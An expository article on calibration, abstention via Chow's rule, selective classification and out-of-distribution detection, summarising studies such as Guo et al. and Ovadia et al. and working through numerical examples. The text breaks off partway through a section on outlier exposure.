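# Calibration, selective prediction and out-of-distribution detection as parts of competent agency

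## Calibration, abstention and unfamiliar inputs

Machine-learning systems learn from a limited range of situations, and people then use them in others. Several lines of research address this problem. Calibration research studies whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Selective prediction lets the system abstain, or decline to answer or act. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to recognize inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Most of this work began with classifiers, programs that label images or text, but it matters at least as much for agents, because an agent that guesses wrong can delete a file or cause a collision.

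A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training goal, when a program can check success, as finding the policy with the highest average success over a distribution of tasks. That average doesn't constrain how the policy behaves in situations to which the distribution gives no weight. Two policies can agree on every training task, tie for the best score, and still do opposite things in the first situation outside the distribution.

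Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a toy case where this is exact. Inputs are either 0 or 1. All the training examples have input 0, and their labels are fair coin flips. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit that was set beforehand by another fair coin flip. A learner with a million examples at input 0 knows no more about the hidden bit than a learner with none, so its best prediction at input 1 is still 50–50. One labeled example at input 1 would reveal the bit. Young also covers the case where a small fraction of the training data comes from input 1 and the labels there are noisy. The number of training examples needed to learn the bit is then inversely proportional to that fraction. If one example in a million comes from input 1, a learner with a few thousand training examples learns almost nothing about the bit.

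A competent agent therefore needs two things that a high average score doesn't guarantee. It needs some signal that its situation is unlike those it learned from, and a safe fallback for when that happens, such as undoing its changes, telling the user that it is stuck, or handing the task to someone else.

### Calibration and how to score it

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class it knows, and its confidence is the probability of the class it picks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every number p, the predictions it makes with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. No finite data set can check this for every p, so in practice researchers sort predictions into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average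 confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size:

ECE = sum over groups of (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Take 100 predictions that fall into three groups:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
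| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.07. The bottom group is underconfident and the other two are overconfident, and because the formula takes absolute values these errors add up instead of canceling. (Over all 100 predictions the average confidence is 0.79 and the accuracy 0.74, a difference of only 0.05.)

Now suppose another forecaster assigns 0.74 to every answer without judging them individually. Since 74 of the 100 are right, the answers form a single group whose confidence matches its accuracy, and the ECE is zero. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the outcome, is perfectly calibrated but completely uninformative. A weather service could do the same by announcing a 30% chance of rain every day in a city where it rains on 30% of days.

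The Brier score closes the loophole. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over cases, and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. The algebra is short. If the event has probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

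p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and since the forecaster controls only q, it does best with q = p.

If the event is "this answer is right", the forecaster in the table scores 0.1805 and the base-rate forecaster scores 0.1924. Lower is better, so the miscalibrated forecaster rightly wins. Ovadia and colleagues break the score down into uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability, which explains the result. Uncertainty is the variability of the outcomes (0.1924 here), resolution is how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall average (0.0174), and reliability is the penalty for miscalibration (0.0055). The base-rate forecaster avoids the small reliability penalty but gives up all of the resolution. ECE has no term for resolution, so a system trained only to minimize ECE could learn to give every answer the same confidence.

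The probability in Guo and colleagues' definition also depends on the distribution of inputs, so calibration is a property of a model and a data set together. A model can be well calibrated on one data set and poorly calibrated on another, as Ovadia and colleagues found when they tested calibration under dataset shift.

### Noise and ignorance

A confidence of 0.5 can have different causes. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would say 50–50 to both. A dictionary would remove their uncertainty about the word, which means head, but not about the toss. Uncertainty from noise in the world is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic. In the usual account, more data can remove only the epistemic part.

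Young's toy case shows that this account is incomplete. The uncertainty about the hidden bit is purely epistemic, yet no amount of further training data reduces it. Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a sample-reducible part, which shrinks with more of the same data, and a mechanism-reducible part, which shrinks only with data from a different source. An agent's uncertainty about situations far from its training is presumably mostly mechanism-reducible, so a bigger training set of the old kind won't remove it. Young also proves that a popular estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement among several independently trained networks, can miss this uncertainty. When the training objective determines a single predictor, the networks converge on it and their disagreement falls to zero, while the real uncertainty remains unchanged.

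Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to measure separately in any case. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner with only two hypotheses left, one on which an event is certain and one on which it is impossible. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it is defined as their number. Both definitions are in use. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite measurements in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The distinction still holds as a claim about causes, but those methods mostly produced the same ranking for both kinds.

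### Chow's rule

The rule for when a classifier should abstain goes back to work on machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, looked for the system with the lowest expected loss when worn type and electrical noise corrupt the characters, and in 1970 Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the resulting rule, which is to reject an input whenever the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold set by the relative losses from error and rejection.

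Arora and colleagues assign a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for abstaining, where c is between 0 and 1. If the chance of success is p, acting earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average, while abstaining always earns c. So the agent should act if p is greater than c and abstain if p is smaller. If p = c, either choice is equally good.

Only the relative distances between the three rewards affect when an agent should act, so a reward of zero for an error can still represent serious damage. If success earns 1, abstaining 0 and an error −4, acting has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p − 4(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.8, the same rule as with c = 0.8. In general, if an error loses k times as much reward as a success gains, relative to abstaining, c is k/(k + 1). Training that rewards only success has c = 0, so acting is better than abstaining whenever there is any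 nonzero chance of success.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the rule for when some errors are worse than others, which is to abstain if the expected loss of the best available answer exceeds the penalty for abstaining. They also prove that a designer who can't specify that penalty should still use a threshold on expected loss, whether the goal is to answer as many inputs as possible within a fixed error rate or to make as few errors as possible while answering a fixed share of inputs.

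All of this takes p to be the true chance of success, but an agent has only an estimate of it. Let c = 0.8, and suppose that on some kind of task a model states a confidence of 0.9 but is right 60% of the time. Since 0.9 exceeds 0.8, it acts and earns 0.6 on average, when abstaining would have earned 0.8. Regret is how much worse an agent does than a stated comparison policy, so this model's regret against always abstaining is 0.2 per task. Underconfidence also reduces what a model earns. One that states 0.7 but would be right 95% of the time abstains, and earns 0.15 less per task than if it had acted.

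*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) points out that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class, which gives a better trade-off between errors and rejections. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that some errors don't matter, because the rule only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability is on. A model that states 0.99 and is right 85% of the time is badly overconfident, but at c = 0.8 the rule makes the same decision with either number.

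The forecaster in the table illustrates both possibilities. At c = 0.8, only the top group passes the threshold, and the average reward is 0.84, the same as correct confidences would have earned. At c = 0.7, the overconfident middle group also passes, and the average reward is 0.76, whereas correct confidences would have earned 0.78. The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but earns less at both thresholds, with 0.80 at c = 0.8 and 0.74 at c = 0.7.

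### Coverage and selective risk

A selective predictor joins a predictor to a rule that decides on which inputs it answers. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those. Neither number means much alone, since a system that answers only its single easiest question can have a selective risk near zero. (Some theory takes a harder line, such as the KWIK model, short for "knows what it knows", which requires every answer to be accurate and bounds the number of "I don't know" replies.)

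In the table, answering only the top group gives 40% coverage and a selective risk of 10%. Adding the middle group raises coverage to 80% and risk to 22.5%, and answering everything raises them to 100% and 26%. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold produces the risk-coverage curve.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that abstaining on some inputs can greatly reduce a network's error rate on the rest. Their network was about 93.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Given a target error rate, their procedure sorts about 5,000 labeled images by the network's confidence and searches for a threshold that keeps as many answers as possible while a statistical bound on the error rate stays under the target with 99.9% probability. They then tested the thresholds on about 5,000 other images.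 With a 1% target, the network answered on 78.6% of the images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it answered on 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

This guarantee does not require calibration. The threshold comes from counted mistakes, so the confidence only has to rank the images, with right answers tending to come before wrong ones. It holds only if later images come from the same distribution as the 5,000.

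A model's calibration can improve without any improvement in how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real selective classifiers with an ideal one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. With 74% accuracy, the ideal classifier would make no errors up to 74% coverage. They attribute the shortfall of real classifiers to label noise, model limits, poor ranking, finite samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Recalibration that rescales confidence scores but preserves their order does little to reduce this shortfall. Replacing 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 in the table with 0.90, 0.65 and 0.60, for example, lowers the ECE from 0.07 to zero but leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged.

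How accurate an agent's confidence must be depends on how designers set its threshold for answering. If they calculate the threshold from how bad an error is compared with an abstention, as in Chow's rule, confidence has to be accurate near the threshold. If they can collect labeled examples from where the agent will be used, confidence only has to rank answers well, because they can choose the threshold by counting errors on those examples. Designers usually lack such examples for unfamiliar inputs.

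### Kinds of shift

Dataset shift is any difference in distribution between the training data and the data a model is used on. Covariate shift is the milder case in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. For example, a photograph of a cat should still be labeled "cat" if it was taken in fog. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as one unknown function that labels both the training and the test data. Other shifts change the answers. When tax law changes, an identical form can call for a different entry than it did last year, and inspecting the form would not reveal the change.

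An OOD input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data. The foggy cat may fit this definition, but researchers often mean a more extreme case, an input whose true class isn't among those the model was trained on, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier. Ovadia and colleagues separate the two cases because they allow different tests. Researchers can compare confidence with accuracy on images like the foggy cat, which have a correct label, but for the letter they can only check whether confidence is low, since none of the ten digits is correct.

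Detectors score each input for strangeness. The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random OOD input as stranger than a random familiar one. If two familiar inputs score 0.2 and 0.5 and two OOD inputs score 0.4 and 0.9, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Like the risk-coverage curve, the AUROC depends only on ranking, so a high value doesn't show where to set the threshold. It also doesn't measure whether the classifier's answers are right.

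### Three separate questions

Discussions of cautious agents often merge three questions: whether an input is unlike the agent's training data, whether the agent's answer is likely to be wrong, and what the agent should do in response.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs on which the model can't recover the right answer, either because the outcome is noisy or because the model is too simple to represent the true relation. Novelty rejection is for inputs too unlike anything in the training data. A smudged digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may resemble thousands of training images and still be impossible to classify reliably. A photo of a cat in fog may resemble nothing in the training set, yet the classifier may label it correctly. A perfect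 novelty detector would reject the cat and accept the digit, even though rejecting the digit would do more to prevent errors.

Confidence is not a safe substitute for a novelty detector either. Most classifiers learn how the label depends on the input, and so where the boundaries between classes lie, but not which inputs are common. An input far from all the training examples can also be far from every boundary, and so get very high confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues conclude that such models can support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection. That is probably too strict as a description of practice, because in the measurements that Kirchhof and colleagues cite, estimates of aleatoric uncertainty detected OOD inputs about as well as estimates of epistemic uncertainty did. But those results come from particular networks and data sets, and nothing in the training of a classifier guarantees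 that they will hold for others.

Deciding whether to act also requires a value for c, which estimates of familiarity and error don't provide. A 70% chance of success justifies an attempt when c is 0.5 but not when c is 0.8. The value of c depends on which fallbacks exist, how well they work and how much harm a mistake would do. Sometimes even the designers can't quantify it, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of disengaging a car's autopilot. It also varies with the situation, since handing the wheel to an attentive driver is worth much more than handing it to a sleeping one.

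An agent may also have options besides acting and abstaining, such as asking a clarifying question. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that an ambiguous request looks like irreducible noise to a system that has to answer at once, while a system that can ask may remove the doubt entirely. Chow's comparison can include asking as another option. Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0 and abstaining 0.6. If the agent has a 50% chance of guessing what the user wants, acting has an expected value of 0.5. If a question raises the chance of success to 95% but subtracts 0.1 for trying the user's patience, asking has an expected value of 0.85 and is the best of the three.

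## Google's 2019 test of calibration under dataset shift

In 2017, poor calibration seemed to be a common fault that was easy to fix. Older neural networks were fairly well calibrated, at least on yes-or-no questions, but Guo and colleagues found that newer ones were usually overconfident. They compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.9%. A much newer 110-layer ResNet made fewer mistakes but had an ECE of 16.5%.

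They traced the overconfidence to the training objective, which rewards a network for putting more probability on the correct label. A large network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still improve its score by becoming more confident. That confidence is justified on the training images, but the network is less accurate on new ones. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities for those images got worse.

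### Temperature scaling

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, known as a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same number T, the temperature, before this step:

probability of class k = e^(z_k / T) ÷ (sum of e^(z_j / T) over all classes j)

Suppose the logits for three classes are 4, 2 and 1. With T = 1, the probability of the top class is 0.84. With T = 2 it is 0.63, and with T = 0.5 it is 0.98. Changing T doesn't change which class is most probable, so the network's accuracy stays the same. To choose T, the designer takes some labeled examples that the network didn't train on and finds the value that gives their correct labels the highest likelihood, which takes a fraction of a second.

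It reduced the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 161-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, from 6.3% to 2.0%. More flexible methods mostly did no better. One that fits a whole matrix of numbers overfitted the held-out examples and raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.5%. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration is a simple error that a single number can largely correct. But they assumed that the training, held-out and test examples come from one distribution, and that assumption fails when an agent is in an unfamiliar situation.

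### The benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues, a team from Google and DeepMind, dropped the assumption. They compared seven sources of confidence:

- the unmodified network ("vanilla");
- temperature scaling, with T fitted on unshifted data;
- dropout, which switches off random units of the network and averages the predictions from many such runs;
- a deep ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten networks with the same training data but different random starting weights;
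- stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value and averages over samples from it;
- cheaper versions of dropout and SVI that apply the randomness only to the last layer (two methods).

The Google team trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested both on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. They tested a digit classifier on rotated and displaced digits. They trained a text classifier on posts about ten newsgroup topics and tested it on posts about ten others. For advertising, they used 37 million examples from the company Criteo, each recording whether a user clicked on an ad. They simulated shift in this data by replacing categories with random ones at increasing rates.

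The researchers also tested classifiers on data for which no available answer was correct: letters for the digit classifier, house numbers for the CIFAR-10 network, and sentences from a general text collection for the newsgroup classifier.

The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE on shifted data, taken over all the corrupted versions of a data set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Criteo, median | Criteo, upper quartile |
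|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | 0.254 | 0.254 |
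| Last-layer SVI | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.162 |

Low ECE on familiar data did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling did well on clean and lightly corrupted images, but its ECE rose as the corruption got stronger. On the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 sets, it was at least 0.18. If all of that is overconfidence, a network with an average confidence of 70% is right at most 52% of the time. This is probably because T is set to correct the gap between confidence and accuracy on clean images. Corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence, so the gap widens and the old T is too small. Temperature scaling was still better than no recalibration on both image collections, but it was worse on the advertising data.

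Accuracy also fell with shift for every method, though ensembles retained the most accuracy on images. They also had the best (lowest) Brier scores on all three data sets. Their median score on CIFAR-10 was 0.299, against 0.392 for temperature scaling and 0.425 for the vanilla network. On ImageNet it was 0.667, against 0.726 and 0.733. Dropout on ImageNet shows why ECE alone can mislead. Its median ECE was less than half the vanilla network's, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.754.

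An ensemble helps because its members tend to agree on familiar inputs and make different mistakes on strange ones. Suppose each of five networks is 90% confident in its choice. If all five choose "cat", the average for "cat" is 90%, but if three choose "cat" and two choose "dog", it is at most 58%. Size alone doesn't explain the gain, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under heavy corruption. Most of the benefit came from the first five members, although ensembles of up to 50 did slightly better. Five networks need five times the computation and storage of one.

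Results were worse on kinds of data not seen in training. In the digit test, most methods were highly confident about letters. SVI was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but the most cautious on unfamiliar inputs, and it would have ranked first if the study had used only this test. But the team found it hard to get SVI working on larger problems, and it did very badly on the advertising data. The team also tested classifiers of bacterial DNA on a mixture of ten species groups from training and 60 new ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

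These scores are a record of 2019, and many newer networks behave differently under shift.

### Confidence far from the training data

A network can be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem that gives a geometric reason for this. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

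Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outward along a straight line. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, every logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the logit that rises fastest (or falls slowest) and the others grows without limit, so the probability of its class approaches 1. The only exception is when two classes have exactly the same slopes in that region, which practically never happens in a trained network.

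With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits. It is 0.73 for a gap of 1, 0.993 for a gap of 5 and 0.99995 for a gap of 10. A temperature of 2 halves every gap, so the network reaches the same confidence twice as far out. No fixed temperature prevents high confidence far out, and neither does a rule that abstains when confidence is low.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit reduces overconfidence. They multiplied the pixel values of noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which typically took a factor of about 8, and then clipped the values to the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped images. On unmodified images, its average confidence was 0.95 for the CIFAR-10 test set, 0.80 for house numbers and 0.83 for noise.

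They also trained networks to spread their confidence evenly across the classes on noise images, including images altered to provoke high confidence. Average confidence then fell to 0.10 on noise, equivalent to a pure guess among ten classes, and to 0.26 on house numbers. It stayed at 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, which show unfamiliar objects but look much more like the training images. A change of architecture can remove the theoretical problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class keeps confidence in the original classes from growing without limit.

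Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more encouraging tendency. On eight data sets of images and text, the networks' outputs moved closer to a constant as the inputs differed more from the training data. This constant was roughly the output that would minimize the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that output is a probability of 10% for each class.

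Their explanation is that, during training, the network's later layers come to respond to the few directions in which the signals from training inputs vary. Signals from a strange input line up less well with those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In a trained network, the biases together produce something close to the best constant guess.

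This is compatible with the theorem, because Hein and colleagues made the signal stronger by multiplying the input, while most of the corruptions Kang and colleagues tried made it weaker. But Kang and colleagues found exceptions. Images altered on purpose to fool a digit classifier produced stronger signals, and the outputs moved away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimates age, perhaps because the network responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles. No known method predicts which strange inputs will weaken the signal.

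Designers can use the drift where it does occur. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which by Chow's rule makes answering worthwhile above 80% confidence. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option and had it choose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, always giving the same label earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining. A network therefore abstains when its predictions drift close enough to these values. In tests on four image data sets, the network abstained more often as the shift grew and earned much more reward than an ordinary classifier. Its reward was also fairly close to that of a policy whose temperature the researchers had fitted on labeled examples of the shifted data.

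The comparison with the ordinary classifier is weak, because that classifier always answered, and a simple confidence threshold would have let it abstain too. Kang and colleagues say that better methods of abstaining probably exist. The experiment is still useful for thinking about agents because it shows that training rewards determine what an agent drifts towards. The model drifted towards abstaining here because any fixed label is usually wrong. If an agent could only attempt a task or abstain, and attempts earned an average reward of 0.7 in training while abstaining earned 0.5, the same drift would make it attempt tasks it doesn't understand.

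### Newer networks

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Vision transformers, which use the type of architecture behind language models, were among the best calibrated. Calibration still got worse as images became more corrupted, but more slowly in these networks than in older ones. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on badly corrupted ones.

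Minderer and colleagues also found that the architectures with the best calibration on familiar images remained the best calibrated on shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues had found no such link, but they compared ways of estimating confidence with much the same network. Changing the architecture can change what a network learns from an image, whereas temperature scaling only rescales the network's output.

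The same study gives two reasons not to rely too heavily on ECE. The measured relation between ECE and accuracy can reverse when researchers sort predictions into a different number of groups. Minderer and colleagues also compared two networks by their total penalty for errors and abstentions. The network with an error rate 8 percentage points lower had a lower penalty than the one with an ECE 0.9 points lower, unless the networks abstained on more than about 70% of inputs.

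*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer pretrained networks were underconfident rather than overconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). The newer networks' ECE fell as corruption increased.

That sounds better than it is, because two errors were canceling out. For example, a network might have 80% confidence and 90% accuracy on clean images, but 72% confidence and 70% accuracy on corrupted ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 10 points to 2, even though the network has become much less accurate. Correcting the underconfidence on clean images might raise its confidence on the corrupted ones to 82%, which is 12 points too high. Hekler and colleagues saw this happen with a network called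 EVA. At the strongest corruption, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.034, and every other recalibration method they tried also raised it.

The improvement also disappeared when they adapted the networks to photographs of skin lesions, where calibration got worse as corruption increased errors, even for the newer designs. Hekler and colleagues suspect that the good results on ImageNet come from pretraining on huge numbers of similar images. But Minderer and colleagues had found that a 300-fold increase in pretraining images had no consistent effect on calibration for one family of networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, is also hard to reconcile with that explanation. Networks pretrained on satellite images were more overconfident than general-purpose ones in all 15 combinations of corruption type and severity. Nobody seems to have a good explanation yet of which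 kinds of pretraining help.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest recent test on realistic shifts, in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models for eight tasks in which the shift came from sources such as a different hospital scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of three improved on single models of both kinds.

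For single models, the most effective method was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the held-out examples used to fit the temperature. This worked even for medical scans, which look nothing like textures. Presumably the added images raise the temperature and so lower confidence on all images, which would explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. With ensembles, adding the textures tended to make calibration worse.

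Methods published in 2026 reduce calibration error further, but it still rises as images become more corrupted. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested several recalibration methods on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. ECE rose with each increase in severity for all of them, including the new method, which performed best. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) changes the training instead and reports a lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of corruption.

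### Why old data can't guarantee calibration on new data

All these methods adjust confidence using examples that are already labeled. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that designers can't choose the right temperature for new data without labels for that data, and that a temperature fitted on old data often doesn't work on new data. A short argument shows that no method can fully avoid this problem.

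Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes, and the new inputs are unlike any of the old ones. Consider two possible worlds with the same old data and the same new inputs. In world A, all the classifier's answers on the new inputs are right, and in world B they are all wrong. A recalibration method that uses only the old labels and the unlabeled new inputs has the same information in both worlds, so it must assign the same confidences. If their average is q, the ECE on the new inputs is 1 − q in world A and q in world B. These add up to 1, so the ECE is 0.5 or more in at least one of the worlds. The safest choice is to state 50% for everything, which doesn't help in deciding when to act. Young's hidden bit is an example where both worlds are equally likely.

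Assuming covariate shift doesn't help, because in each world a single fixed rule can label both the old and new inputs, and the designer can't tell from the old data how that rule labels other inputs. Recalibrating on the old data can help if the old and new inputs overlap. If 10% of the held-out photographs show fog and 60% of those seen in use do, the designer can give foggy examples six times their old weight, reduce the weight of the rest, and recalibrate. This works only if the held-out set contains enough foggy photographs and only the share of foggy photographs has changed.

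A spam filter can be corrected under a different assumption, that the share of spam changes but spam and ordinary messages each look the same as before. Suppose spam rises from 20% of messages to 50%. The odds of spam go from 1:4 to 1:1, so the filter should multiply its odds for every message by 4, and a stated probability of 0.5 becomes 0.8. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives this correction in terms of log-odds. If spammers also change their wording, the correction is no longer guaranteed to work. Guarantees for language models have the same weakness. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that its guarantee no longer holds when the test data differ in distribution from the calibration data.

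Labels from the new setting can replace the assumption, and a small number may be enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites work by Li and Yang in which as few as 50 labeled examples recovered most of the lost calibration. But even with labels, if a network gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence, no temperature can separate them. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports this problem with degraded images. Someone also has to obtain the labels, which for an agent in a new situation may mean letting it act and seeing what goes wrong.

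## Detecting images from outside the training data

If nobody can guarantee accurate confidence on unfamiliar inputs, a model can instead try to detect those inputs and abstain on them. A detector gives each image a score and rejects the images on one side of a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure its miss rate, which is the share of out-of-distribution images it also accepts. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score.

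### Scores from a classifier

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, also known as the maximum softmax probability:

score(x) = largest p(k | x) over all classes k

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that a classifier's confidence can help detect OOD inputs even when that confidence is badly wrong. Their digit classifier was on average 91% confident about random noise, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because its confidence in real digits was usually higher. The AUROC was 0.95 for detecting photographs of scenes with a CIFAR-10 classifier. Results were worse when the OOD inputs resembled the training data. The AUROC was 0.75 for newsgroup posts on topics absent from training, and 0.61 for telling words in blogs from words in newspaper text.

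Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 10 and 5 give the same confidence as logits of 4 and −1. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that tells the two pairs apart:

energy E(x) = −log(sum of e^(z_k) over all classes k)

The energy is about −10 for the first pair and −4 for the second, and a higher energy suggests that an input is out-of-distribution (OOD). In one of the paper's examples, a network's confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an image of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD image collections, the energy score cut the average miss rate from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on the texture and house-number collections.

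Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar images. But the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes the energy without changing the loss. Training therefore doesn't force familiar images to have lower energy, even if they often do.

Another score uses the network's features, usually the numbers in the last layer before the logits. The method in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) has three basic steps:

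1. Record the features of the training images, and compute the mean μ_c for each class c.
2. Compute one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class means.
3. For a new image with features h, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean and take the smallest:

distance(x) = smallest (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) over all classes c

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales distances by the usual spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An image 2 units from the mean on the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, while one 2 units away on the second has 2²/0.25 = 16. The full method also shifts each image slightly towards its nearest class, repeats the calculation for every layer and combines the results with learned weights. Tuning the method requires samples of the OOD data it will have to detect, as *Why Should we Combine Training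 and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2019) notes, and designers don't normally have those samples.

They can, however, collect other outliers and train on them. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, give the loss for the best-known version, outlier exposure:

loss = classification loss on familiar images + λ × cross-entropy between the network's probabilities on outliers and a uniform distribution

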